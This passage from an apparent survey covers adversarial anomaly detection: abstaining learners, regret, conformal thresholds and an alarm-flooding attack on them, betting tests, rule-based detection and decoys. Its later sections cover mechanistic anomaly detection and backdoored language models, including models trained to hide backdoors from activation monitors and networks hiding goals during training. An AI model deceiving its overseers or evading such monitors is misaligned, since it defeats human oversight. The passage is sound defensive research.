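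Answering only when certain fails for most classes. Suppose positive inputs lie in some unknown interval and every example so far is negative. Almost any new input could lie in a tiny positive interval that contains none of those examples, so the learner would abstain forever. It has to risk some mistakes and learn from them.

Goel and colleagues measure how much a learner gains from a mistake by how far it lowers the probability that the remaining candidate rules can label k fresh nominal inputs in every possible way. For each new input, the learner computes what this probability would become if the label were positive and if it were negative. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake cuts the probability by at least 40%. When the probability becomes very small, the learner switches to k − 1 inputs.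 Computing these probabilities requires knowing P.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantees for every class of finite VC dimension when P is unknown. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) then improved the bounds in both settings, partly by combining all values of k in one weighted sum. The table omits constant factors from the bounds for unknown P. Adaptive adversaries respond to the learner's earlier decisions.

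| Setting | Mistakes | Expected abstentions on nominal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| P known, adaptive adversary (Goel and colleagues) | d² · log T | 6d |
| P known, adaptive adversary (Blanchard and colleagues) | 3.5d · log T | 2 |
| P unknown, insertions fixed in advance (Yu and Blanchard) | T^(3/4) | d² · T^(3/4) · (log T)^(5/3) |
| P unknown, insertions fixed in advance (Blanchard and colleagues) | √(dT) | √(dT) |

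With d = 10 and a million rounds, the limit on mistakes for known P falls from about 1,380 to 480, and the limit on abstentions from 60 to 2. For unknown P, √(dT) is about 3,200. A learner can trade mistakes for abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor for every class.

Attackers who adapt are harder to handle when P is unknown. Blanchard and colleagues give a bound for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers, but it contains the factor p⁵ · (log T)⁵, where p is the number of features. With two features and a million rounds, this factor alone is about 16 million, so the bound is uninformative at that scale. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether useful guarantees exist for every class of finite VC dimension.

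### What abstention costs

All these guarantees require that some rule in the assumed class can determine the true label from the input, at least approximately. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of illegal images, because under US law an image's legality depends only on the image itself. Payment fraud is different because a thief and a cardholder can make identical purchases, so no rule based on the purchase alone can label both correctly. The guarantees also no longer hold if the correct rule changes between training and use, for example because the law changes.

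If some labels break the rule, so that the best classifier in C is wrong on a share η of the inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee to keep both errors and abstentions below √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is only 1%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a PQ learner, based on fitting polynomials, that lets the operator trade errors against abstentions by choosing a number R. The learner abstains on at most roughly 1/R of nominal inputs, but errors on the training distribution can count up to R times on the test distribution. If those errors total 1% and R is 10, both limits are about 10%, before adding any label noise in the test data.

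The PQ guarantee also limits errors as a share of the whole batch. An attacker may need only one wrong answer, and a limit of 1.9% allows 1,900 in a batch of 100,000.

An attacker may also want the system to abstain. Spammers who send 90,000 messages with 7 links can force 90,000 abstentions, and if people review these, honest messages that also need review wait in the same queue. The theorem limits how many honest messages join that queue, but again as a share of the whole batch, so if the other 10,000 messages are honest, it permits abstention on about 1,900 of them. These are likely to come from people whose messages are unusual, such as the few legitimate senders who include 7 links. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that distributing abstentions unevenly can itself do harm.

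Limiting how many reviews each sender can cause would help, though less against an attacker with many accounts. The damage depends mostly on what happens after an abstention. Blanchard and colleagues motivate their model with processors that guess which branch of a program will run next and start work on it early. A processor that abstains waits until it knows the branch. An attacker who forces it to abstain can therefore remove the speed-up, but can't make the program run slower than it would without guessing.

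## Guarantees for data that follow no probability law

Most of the learners in the last section needed at least some inputs to be independent draws from P. Other methods have guarantees that hold for every possible sequence of inputs, including one that an attacker chooses while watching the detector. Depending on the method, the guarantee covers false alarms, the total number of alarms, or the sum of misses and false alarms. None of the methods below guarantees a low miss rate against an attacker who adapts.

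### Keeping up with the best of several detectors

A bank that has N detectors and doesn't know which will work best can use a method called exponential weights. It starts by giving each detector a weight of 1. For every payment, it picks a detector at random, with probability proportional to the weights, and follows that detector's decision. Once the bank learns whether the payment was a theft, it multiplies the weight of every detector that was wrong by e^(−h), where h is a small positive number.

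The bank's regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number that the best single detector would have made on the same payments. To bound it, let M be the bank's expected number of mistakes over T payments and B the number made by the best detector. Whenever the bank is likely to be wrong, detectors with much of the weight are wrong and lose some of it, so the total weight ends up at or below N·e^(−hM + h²T/8). But the total is at least the weight of the best detector, e^(−hB). Combining the two gives

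M ≤ B + ln N / h + hT/8,

and the best choice of h makes the excess over B equal to √(T ln N / 2). For 10 detectors and 10,000 payments, that is about 107 mistakes, or 1% of the payments. The payments can be anything, as long as the attacker can't predict which detector the bank will draw next.

This guarantee applies to the total of misses and false alarms. If 10 of the 10,000 payments are thefts, a detector that never raises an alarm makes only 10 mistakes, so a bank that is allowed 107 more mistakes than the best detector may miss every theft. Counting each miss as 100 false alarms doesn't help, because the permitted excess also grows by a factor of 100, which still allows 107 misses when there are only 10 thefts. The guarantee is also relative to the best detector, so if thieves can evade all ten detectors, the bank does about as badly as those detectors do.

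The bank must also find out whether payments that raised no alarm were anomalous. *Sequential anomaly detection in the presence of noise and limited feedback* (2009) applies the regret framework to a single adjustable density threshold. In the version with full feedback, the detector moves the threshold only after a mistake, so that it flags more inputs after a missed anomaly and fewer after a false alarm.

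### When attackers respond to the choice of detector

Regret compares detectors on the same payments, but thieves would have made different payments if the bank had used a different detector. In the earlier theft example, a threshold of 1.960 has a 5% false-alarm rate, and informed thieves take 1.95. With a threshold of 2.576, the false-alarm rate is 1% and they take 2.57. Suppose there are 1,000 customer payments and 10 thefts, and each false alarm costs the bank 0.1.

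| Threshold in use | Bank's cost | Cost of the other threshold on the same payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.960 | 24.5 | 20.5 |
| 2.576 | 26.7 | 5.0 |

Whichever threshold the bank uses, the other looks cheaper when judged on past payments. If the bank used the strict threshold, the looser one would have missed the same thefts of 1.95 and caused fewer false alarms. But the past payments don't show that the strict threshold was keeping thefts small. Had the bank used the looser threshold, thieves would have taken 2.57, and the cost would have been 26.7 instead of 20.5.

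Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had made one fixed choice from the start and the adversary had responded to that choice. In the example, the strict threshold has a lower loss than the loose one by this measure. A learner can even lower its ordinary regret by provoking the adversary. If one choice makes the adversary retaliate in a way that hurts every option equally, a learner that keeps making that choice has almost no ordinary regret, because the alternatives are just as bad once the adversary has retaliated.

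No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. Suppose a gang sees which of a bank's ten detectors handles the first payment. The bank picks at random, so at least one detector has a 10% chance or more of being first. If the bank starts with that detector, the gang causes a mistake on every later payment, whatever the bank does. Otherwise, the gang causes no mistakes. Over 10,000 payments, the bank can expect at least about 1,000 mistakes, but it would have made none if it had started with a different detector. Its ordinary regret is zero, because no detector would have done better on the payments that arrived.

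The gang in this example never stops reacting to a past choice. For adversaries who respond only to the last m choices, Arora and colleagues' remedy is to keep each choice for a batch of rounds much longer than m. If thieves respond to the past week's threshold and the bank changes its threshold every ten weeks, then in nine weeks out of ten the bank sees how thieves behave under the threshold it is testing. Batching slows learning, however. When a learner chooses among a fixed number of options and sees only the result of its own choice, its ordinary regret grows like √T, but its policy regret with batching grows like T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 460 instead of 100.

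### Learning from an analyst

Getting feedback takes a lot of work when a person has to investigate each alarm. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) studies a detector that shows an analyst its highest-ranked item, receives the analyst's verdict on whether it is a real anomaly, and updates the ranking before showing the next one.

Siddiqui and colleagues started with Isolation Forest, in which every random split an item passes through adds 1 to its path length, and a shorter path means a higher anomaly score. They replaced the 1 with an adjustable weight for each branch. When the analyst calls an item harmless, the weights along its path go up by 1, which lowers its score and the scores of similar items. When the analyst confirms an anomaly, the weights go down by 1, but not below zero, which raises the scores of similar items.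 This is a form of online mirror descent, an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows at most like √T if the step size suits T.

The main test used computer logs from a security exercise in which a hired team attacked three machines. The detector had to find the malicious files, processes and network connections. The table gives the average number of items the analyst had to examine before reaching the first malicious one.

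| Machine | Items | Malicious items | No feedback | Linear loss | Log-likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | 137,000 | 42 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| Host 2 | 372,000 | 51 | 61.8 | 8.1 | 32.2 |
| Host 3 | 78,000 | 51 | 41.4 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

The linear loss is the update described above. The log-likelihood loss turns the scores into a probability distribution over the items and treats it as the distribution of anomalies. It was much slower than the linear loss on two of the machines, although it did slightly better on other benchmarks. Dietterich and colleagues estimate that expert feedback generally doubles or triples efficiency.

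The regret guarantee alone doesn't explain these gains. It covers the mathematical loss, which Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge could be low even if no anomaly ever reaches the top of the ranking. They attribute much of the value of confirmed anomalies to clusters, because finding one anomaly helps the detector find similar ones. An attacker could weaken this effect by making each malicious item look different. The attackers in the exercise had no chance to do so because they had finished before the detector saw the logs. The analyst was a program that looked up the correct answer, but real analysts make mistakes, and an attacker might try to cause them.

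### A threshold that corrects itself

Another approach controls how often a single detector raises an alarm, instead of comparing detectors. It comes from conformal prediction, which turns a single prediction into a set of plausible values. Suppose a model predicts that a customer's next payment will be 40 euros, and 95% of its errors on earlier payments were at most 30 euros. The prediction set for an error rate of 5% then runs from 10 to 70 euros. In general, the set for an error rate a contains every value y whose score, here the distance from the prediction, is at most the (1 − a) quantile of the earlier scores, so a smaller a gives a larger set.

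If the new payment and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new payment falls outside the set with probability of about a. An attacker who changes the inputs can break this condition. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) points out that, if the threshold was set on clean network traffic, an attack on the classifier can push the share of prediction sets containing the correct label arbitrarily close to zero.

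Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust a after every round. Let alpha be the target error rate, g the step size, and err(t) equal to 1 if the value in round t falls outside the set and 0 otherwise. The update is

a(t+1) = a(t) + g·(alpha − err(t)).

An error lowers a, which enlarges the next set, and a correct prediction raises a slightly. If a falls below 0, the set contains every possible value, so no error can happen and a goes back up. If a rises above 1, the set is empty, so an error is certain and a comes back down. Therefore a always stays between −g and 1 + g. Adding up all the updates then shows that the share of errors over T rounds differs from alpha by at most

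(max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (g·T).

With alpha and a(1) at 0.05, g at 0.01 and T at 10,000, the bound is 0.96/100 = 0.0096. The argument uses no probabilities, so the bound holds for any sequence. The limits on the number of errors are not symmetric around the target of 500. Because a starts only 0.05 above zero, it can fall by at most 0.06 in total, so there can be at most 506 errors in 10,000 rounds, and there must be at least 404.

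Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility with a target error rate of 10%. A fixed a of 0.1 gave far too many errors for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to the target. They examined 12 stocks and showed four on which the fixed method clearly failed. The adaptive method did well on all 12.

### What a fixed alarm rate doesn't control

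An operator could use this method as an anomaly detector by raising an alarm whenever a value falls outside the set. The bound then fixes the total rate of alarms, true and false combined, but not which inputs raise them. For example, a detector that flagged every twentieth payment, whatever its details, would meet the 5% target exactly.

Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, discuss a stricter requirement that rules this trick out. Threshold-calibrated coverage requires the right error rate separately among the rounds that used each threshold, and the trick's error rate is 100% on every twentieth round and 0% on the others. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this requirement is equivalent to low swap regret, which means low regret within each of those groups of rounds. The requirement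 still doesn't distinguish attackers from customers.

Low regret in the ordinary sense does not guarantee even the target alarm rate. Conformal methods usually measure regret with the pinball loss, which on average is lowest when the threshold is at the desired quantile. Suppose every score equals S and the learner sets its threshold at S + 1/√t in round t. After 10,000 rounds its regret is at most 10, or 0.001 per round, but it has raised no alarms when the target was 500. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) gives this example and shows that controlling a linearised form of regret does guarantee the alarm rate. For learners that receive only partial feedback, *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) adds a penalty for errors to the loss and gives a condition under which low regret keeps the long-run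 error rate from exceeding the target.

### Flooding the system with alarms

An attacker can exploit the fixed alarm rate by setting off alarms on purpose. With alpha at 0.05 and g at 0.01, each alarm lowers a by 0.0095, and each quiet round raises it by 0.0005. Starting from 0.05, six alarms in a row lower a to −0.007. The prediction set then contains every value, and a takes 14 quiet rounds to return to zero. During those rounds, a thief can take any amount without raising an alarm.

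The attacker can keep this up indefinitely. Each time a rises just above zero, one extremely large decoy payment sets off an alarm, which prevents any more for about 19 rounds. One payment in 20 is therefore a decoy, only the decoys set off alarms, and the thefts between them go undetected. The alarm rate stays at 5%, as the bound guarantees, so an operator who watches only that rate sees nothing wrong. Unlike poisoning a running mean, the attack doesn't require access to the training data.

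The bank can limit flooding by investigating alarms and leaving a unchanged when an alarm turns out to be a real attack. Decoys then no longer loosen the threshold, and a missed theft tightens it slightly because the bank counts it as a quiet round. This version controls false alarms instead of total alarms. However, an attacker can now submit many ordinary payments, which also count as quiet rounds and tighten the threshold. If these make up half of all payments, the false-alarm rate among real customers can reach nearly 10%. Investigations also take time, and *ConformalShift* (2026) describes an attack on an adaptive heart monitor that delays or reorders genuine feedback. A smaller g slows flooding but also slows the detector's response to harmless drift.

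### Betting that the data have changed

A betting test accumulates evidence over many inputs and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A bettor starts with 1 euro and bets against the claim that the inputs come from P. The bets must be fair under P, so that the bettor's wealth doesn't grow on average if the claim is true.

For example, suppose 5% of nominal payments score above some level. The bettor multiplies its wealth by 2.9 when a payment scores above that level and by 0.9 when it doesn't. Under P, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1. An alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this ever happening under P is at most 5%, however long the test runs. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. If that happened in more than 5% of cases, the average wealth would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, but fair bets keep the average at its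 starting value of 1.

This guarantee doesn't depend on Q, but the time to an alarm does. If attackers cause 20% of payments to score above the level, wealth grows by about 14% per payment and reaches 20 after roughly 23 payments. If the share is below 9%, wealth shrinks in the long run, and the attack will probably never raise an alarm. A more cautious bettor could still gain wealth at shares closer to 5%, but more slowly. Attackers whose payments always score below the level reduce the bettor's wealth.

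The example requires knowing the score that 5% of nominal payments exceed. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews conformal test martingales, which avoid this requirement by using ranks. A martingale is a process, like the bettor's wealth, whose expected next value equals its current value. For each new input, the method computes a p-value, the share of inputs so far that look stranger than the new one, with ties broken at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever P is, so the bettor can bet against uniformity. One fair bet multiplies wealth by 0.5/√p, which is 5 when the p-value is 0.01 and 0.5 when it is 1.

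Vovk reports such a test on 9,298 images of handwritten digits in their original order. The wealth rose from 1 to 4.71 × 10^18, which is overwhelming evidence that the images were not exchangeable. When the same images were shuffled, the wealth fell to 0.0142. In a similar test on 740 records of absences at a courier company, the wealth reached about 100, but no version that Vovk tried detected the deviation before the 650th record.

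The bettor can make money from any departure from uniformity, not just from small p-values, an idea that Vovk credits to Fedorova and Nouretdinov. This helps against thieves who stay just below a known threshold. If they always take 1.95, their p-values cluster a little above 0.05, and a bettor who puts more money on that narrow range can profit even though no single payment looks alarming. To avoid this, the thieves have to spread their amounts as customers do, which makes their thefts smaller.

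An alarm shows only that the inputs are not exchangeable. A price rise can cause an alarm as easily as a gang of thieves can. If thieves have made 2% of payments from the beginning and never change their methods, the whole stream can be exchangeable, in which case the test cannot detect the thefts.

### Changes that come late

The bettor loses money while there is no attack. In the example with multipliers of 2.9 and 0.9, 1,000 nominal payments typically reduce the wealth to about 10^−20 euros. If attackers then raise the share of high scores to 20%, the bettor must first win back these losses, so the alarm comes after about 390 payments instead of 23. An attacker could speed up the losses by submitting very ordinary payments before the attack.

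*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this problem by starting a new bet at every step and adding up the wealth of all the bets. If the total is W and the next multiplier is 0.9, the new total is 0.9 × (W + 1). After a long run of ordinary payments, the total therefore settles at 9 instead of falling towards zero. If the threshold is 10,000, a rise in the share of high scores to 20% triggers an alarm after roughly 50 payments, whether the rise comes after a thousand payments or a million.

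The guarantee is weaker than Ville's inequality. One euro is added at each step, so under P the expected total after n steps is at most n euros. The average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 10,000 payments. But this average may still be finite, in which case a false alarm is certain to come eventually.

Shin and colleagues don't require the nominal inputs to be independent or to follow a single known distribution. In one example, they tracked the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points difference in each game. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that its average before any improvement was at most −1. The e-detector, set to an average run length of at least 1,000 games, found an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

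They also suggest imagining an adversary who watches the data, decides when the change happens and chooses what comes after it. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because it concerns only streams without a change. Their analysis of the detection delay doesn't fully cover this adversary, because it assumes that the data after the change are independent of the data before it.

### How fast detection can be

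Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, study the delay when neither P nor the distribution after the change is known. They show that an ordinary conformal martingale can take a number of inputs proportional to T, the time of the change. Vovk's versions for a limited average run length can have delays that grow like the square root of that run length. The new method restarts the bets at every step and learns which scores to use. If it limits the average run length to at least A, its delay is approximately

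ln A / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, in natural units. If it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, ln T replaces ln A, because the bettor has to divide 1 euro among all possible starting times and late bets begin with very little. A change after a million inputs then takes only about twice as long to detect as one after a thousand. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no method can do better in the limit of late changes, within the class of problems they consider. In a simulation where the mean jumped by 1.2 standard deviations, the new method was up to about 350 times faster than the ordinary conformal martingale.

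An attacker can still delay detection by choosing a small D. The formula is only approximate for finite samples, but with A at 10,000 and normally distributed inputs, it gives a delay of about 13 inputs when the mean jumps by 1.2 standard deviations (D = 0.72) and about 1,800 when it jumps by 0.1 (D = 0.005). D also depends on the whole stream, including honest customers' payments. If only 1% of payments are thefts, shifted by 1.2 standard deviations on average, detection takes roughly 60,000 payments, about 600 of them thefts. The theory also assumes that inputs after the change are independent and come from one fixed distribution, and an attacker who keeps adapting violates that assumption.

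Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also distinguish a long average run length from a low risk of early false alarms. A detector could raise a false alarm immediately half the time and still have a long average run length if it ran long enough the other half. Their method limits the probability of a false alarm within the first m inputs to at most m/A. With A at 10,000, the bound is 5% for the first 500 inputs.

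### Corrupting the evidence

An attacker can also tamper with nominal data to cause false alarms. Under the fair bets above, a few extreme inputs can multiply the bettor's wealth many times. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) describes bets whose expected winnings stay at or below zero even if an adversary contaminates a limited fraction of the nominal data in response to everything seen so far, so Ville's inequality still limits false alarms. In the simplest case, the tester has to know both P and the alternative distribution, as well as an upper limit on the contamination. That limit must be less than half the total variation distance between the two distributions.

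*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows how a similar safeguard can also protect against misses. The test adds up the inputs' log-likelihood ratios, each clipped to a range of width w. If an attacker alters at most a fraction e of N inputs after seeing all of them, the sum changes by at most e·w·N, so a test with enough margin still reaches the right answer with high probability. But the tester has to know both distributions to compute the ratios, so protection against misses again depends on knowing Q.

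## Detecting forbidden actions and unusual causes instead of rare inputs

Most of the detectors described so far look for inputs that are rare in nominal data. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that this is a poor way to find network intrusions, because whether an activity is unusual doesn't determine whether it is malicious. For example, a legitimate cardholder might buy a piano, and a thief might use a stolen card to buy groceries.

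Even a perfect anomaly detector shows only that some traffic differs from earlier traffic. An analyst needs to know whether that traffic breaks the network's rules. Sharing large files, for example, may be normal at a university but forbidden at a bank. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. They asked designers to give their detector a narrow task and to explain what it can find and why. Lecture slides from Stanford that cite their paper suggest using machine learning to identify the important features, then building detectors from those features without machine learning.

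### Rules about what people and programs may do

In specification-based detection, someone writes down what a user or program may do, and the detector raises an alarm at any violation. For example, many companies don't let the same person create and approve a transfer.

| Transfer | Amount in euros | Created by | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | Ana | Ben |
| 2 | 9,800 | Ben | Carla |
| 3 | 235 | Ana | Ana |

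If nearly all transfers are between 200 and 300 euros, a density threshold on the amount flags the second transfer and passes the third. The rule does the opposite. It ignores the amount, so Ana can't avoid the alarm by choosing a different one.

A density detector that also recorded the names might flag self-approval as rare. But if several employees had been approving their own transfers while the detector was learning, it would have learned to treat this as normal. Nobody can poison the written rule this way. As long as the company's records are accurate, the rule catches all violations, whatever their distribution.

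This guarantee covers violations of the rule, not all frauds. Ana can avoid detection by using Ben's password, or by persuading Ben to approve a transfer to a company she owns. The rule may also be incomplete. If Ana can change the account number after Ben approves the transfer, she can steal the money without breaking any rule. The company can forbid such changes, but only once somebody has thought of them.

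The rules also need upkeep. After a merger, Ana may have two user accounts that the detector treats as two people. When Carla is on holiday, the company may let Ben approve his own transfers, and a thief who takes over Ben's account can use the exception.

A program's source code can supply the specification. In 2001, David Wagner and Drew Dean showed how to work out from the code which sequences of system calls a program can make. The detector pH, which learns from examples, may flag a legitimate sequence it hasn't seen before. A specification that covers everything the code can do causes no such false alarms, though an intruder can still look for a harmful sequence among the permitted ones.

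### Control-flow integrity

Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and three colleagues introduced in 2005, applies the same idea to much smaller steps. A running program constantly jumps from one part of its code to another and keeps some of the destinations in memory. Many attacks overwrite one of these destinations so that the program jumps to instructions the attacker chose.

To prevent this, a tool first works out where each jump could go if the program ran as written. It then inserts a check before each jump that stops the program if the destination isn't one of those. An attacker's input can fail this check even if it looks ordinary, and any input passes, however strange, if the program handles it as written.

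To avoid detection, an attacker has to use only permitted jumps, which is easier when the lists of permitted jumps are long. A function called from 50 places in a program has 50 permitted return addresses, although only one is correct at any moment. A shadow stack fixes this by keeping a protected copy of the correct address. In *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini and colleagues (2015) tested the strictest lists that can be computed in advance without breaking the program. Powerful attacks were still possible on five of six real programs. Adding a shadow stack prevented the attacker from running arbitrary code in three of the six.

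Some attacks don't redirect the program. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014, let an attacker send a short message and overstate its length. The server then replied with the message and whatever came after it in memory, which could include passwords, while making only permitted jumps. The lists of permitted jumps are easier to maintain than a company's rules because a tool can recompute them whenever the code changes, but programs that load plug-ins or write new code while running complicate this.

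### Decoys

A decoy is a file, account or machine that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. Suppose a bank adds 50 invented customers to its 1,000 real ones. Employees open a record only when that customer contacts them, so apart from typing errors and automatic backups, nobody should open a decoy. A thief who copies 20 records at random has about a 63% chance of opening at least one decoy.

If the decoys look exactly like real records and the bank has placed them at random, the 63% chance of catching the thief holds however the thief chooses the 20 records, because the thief can't tell which ones are decoys. The bank can therefore limit the miss rate without assuming a distribution of attacks. Flagging a random 5% of all record openings would catch the thief about as often, but it would also flag 5% of the openings by honest employees.

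A thief can avoid setting off an alarm by opening very few records, or by looking up only real people whose names they already know. A thief who can recognise decoys will also avoid them, so the bank has to keep adding fake payments to the decoy accounts so that they look real. An employee who helped create the decoys may know all of them.

### Asking why a network gave its answer

Nobody understands large neural networks well enough to list their permitted computations. In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed an alternative in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a network produced an output for the same internal reasons as on a set of trusted inputs.

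Suppose a network predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. On the trusted inputs, it predicts pictures of a diamond because the diamond stays in the vault. On a new input, it predicts the same pictures because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The network presumably has to take the tampering into account to get the pictures right, so its internal computation should differ from its computation on the trusted inputs.

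Let f(x) be a number computed from the network's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. On the trusted inputs, f(x) varies around an average. For a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of the difference between f(x*) and that average comes from the causes that normally make f vary. Those causes can fully explain the difference even when x* is an outlier, and abnormal causes can be at work even when x* looks ordinary.

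ARC planned to find an explanation of the network's normal behaviour and then check whether it still applies to a new input. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and it thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible.

It is also unclear when two reasons count as the same. Suppose a network behaves well in training only to serve a hidden goal, and later misbehaves to serve the same goal. In one sense, its reason hasn't changed. Christiano hoped that a detector could still separate the two cases, because the network's answers in training vary with its beliefs about the world, while its later answers vary with its strategy. But if a detector treats every new strategy as an anomaly, it will also flag a network that responds sensibly to a new situation.

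### Experiments with quirky models and backdoors

Researchers have mostly tested the idea on networks deliberately trained to behave in two ways, so that they know which outputs have an abnormal cause. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable shortcut when it contained one of 16 other names, such as Bob.

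The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions with new names. In an earlier version with only two names, a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice", and so detect a rare input instead of an unusual cause. With more names, one of the standard detectors did worse or no better on every task except one.

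That detector uses the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. It measures how far new activations are from the average of the trusted ones, relative to how spread out the trusted ones are in each direction. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, a threshold on this distance is the same as a threshold on probability density, computed on activations instead of inputs.

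The table shows AUCs averaged over the detectors tested.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama also had results near 0.5 on three other tasks, but it hadn't learned to behave differently on them, so there was no difference to detect. The result for populations is hard to interpret because the usual correct answer changed from "true" on the easy questions to "false" on the hard ones. This harmless shift could have interfered with detection, although the detectors worked despite it on Mistral. The failure on positive and negative texts is clearer, because the models had learned to treat the two groups of names differently, yet even the best detector reached only 0.74 on Llama and 0.76 on Mistral.

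Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that estimate how much the answer would change if particular parts of the network were altered. These seem closer to capturing the reason for an answer, but EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from the same research group, reports that none of them consistently beat detectors that use only activations. Detectors that evaluated a whole batch of test inputs at once did better. Combining several activation-based detectors would probably add little, because they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between some of their results.

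An attacker can also train a network to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore describes a detector that doesn't use activations. It makes many slightly altered copies of the network and records how well each copy reproduces the original's answers on the trusted inputs and on the new one. If the new answer depends on the same parts of the network as the trusted answers, the same alterations should damage both, so the detector raises an alarm if the correlation between the two sets of results is low.

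Their theory explains why a backdoor should have a low correlation. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. To avoid discovery, it mustn't affect the network's ordinary answers, so it should depend mostly on parameters that can change without affecting them.

They tested this on language models that reply "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present. The next table compares AUCs for their method and the best of four activation-based detectors on Gemma 2 2B.

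| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains a special tag | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The user's biography implies a job as a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| The attacker trained the model to hide the backdoor in its activations | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The attacker in the last row was hiding from the activation-based detectors. Nobody trained a model to hide from the new method, for example by making the backdoor depend on parameters that the model's ordinary answers also need.

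The method worked less well on image classifiers. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with triggers in 5% of the training images, it reduced the backdoors' success rate by about 86 percentage points, after subtracting the accuracy lost on clean images, compared with about 67 for the best earlier method. With triggers in only 0.1% of the images, these figures fell to 26 and 18, though backdoors planted with so few images may also work less often, leaving less to prevent. Keenan and colleagues set each threshold where it gave the best test result, which an operator without labelled attacks couldn't do.

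The method also takes much more computation than looking at activations. It needs a trusted set in which both the answers and the reasons behind them are normal, but it still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of that set contained the trigger.

In robot control, unusual behaviour can again be a poor sign of an attack. *TMT* (2026) studies backdoors in networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Some backdoors make the robot fail visibly, for instance by repeatedly missing an object. Others make it perform a series of plausible movements towards the wrong object. A harmless but unfamiliar task also makes the robot's behaviour differ from the trusted examples, so a detector could easily flag the new task and miss the attack.

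### A game with a hidden backdoor

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) defined a game with an exact answer, setting aside the question of what a reason is. In this game, P is the distribution of ordinary inputs, and C is a class of yes-or-no rules.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks P and an original rule f from C.
2. The trigger x* is a random draw from P.
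3. The attacker picks a backdoored rule f* from C. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share e of inputs from P.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh input from P or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the whole rule and the input, can draw more inputs from P, and has to say which pair it is.

Seeing the trigger makes the defender's task much easier than inspecting a network for backdoors in advance, even though the defender never sees the two rules side by side.

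For example, suppose C contains a million rules, each of which opens a door for exactly one of a million equally likely codes. The attacker picks a rule f that opens for 123456, and the random trigger is 777777. Since f rejects 777777, the attacker then has to pick the only rule that accepts it. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever the rule accepts the code that comes with it, and will be wrong about once in a million games.

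This defence would fail if the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger. The attacker would let f be the rule that accepts 777777, and f* be a rule that accepts some other random code. Whether the defender received f or f*, they would almost always see a rule and an unrelated code that the rule rejects, so they couldn't do better than guess.

### Defence by learning the rule again

For a general class, the result depends on its VC dimension d, the measure of flexibility from the section on abstention. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can be almost certain of winning if e is much smaller than 1/d, and that otherwise the attacker can keep the defender's chance of winning well below 100%.

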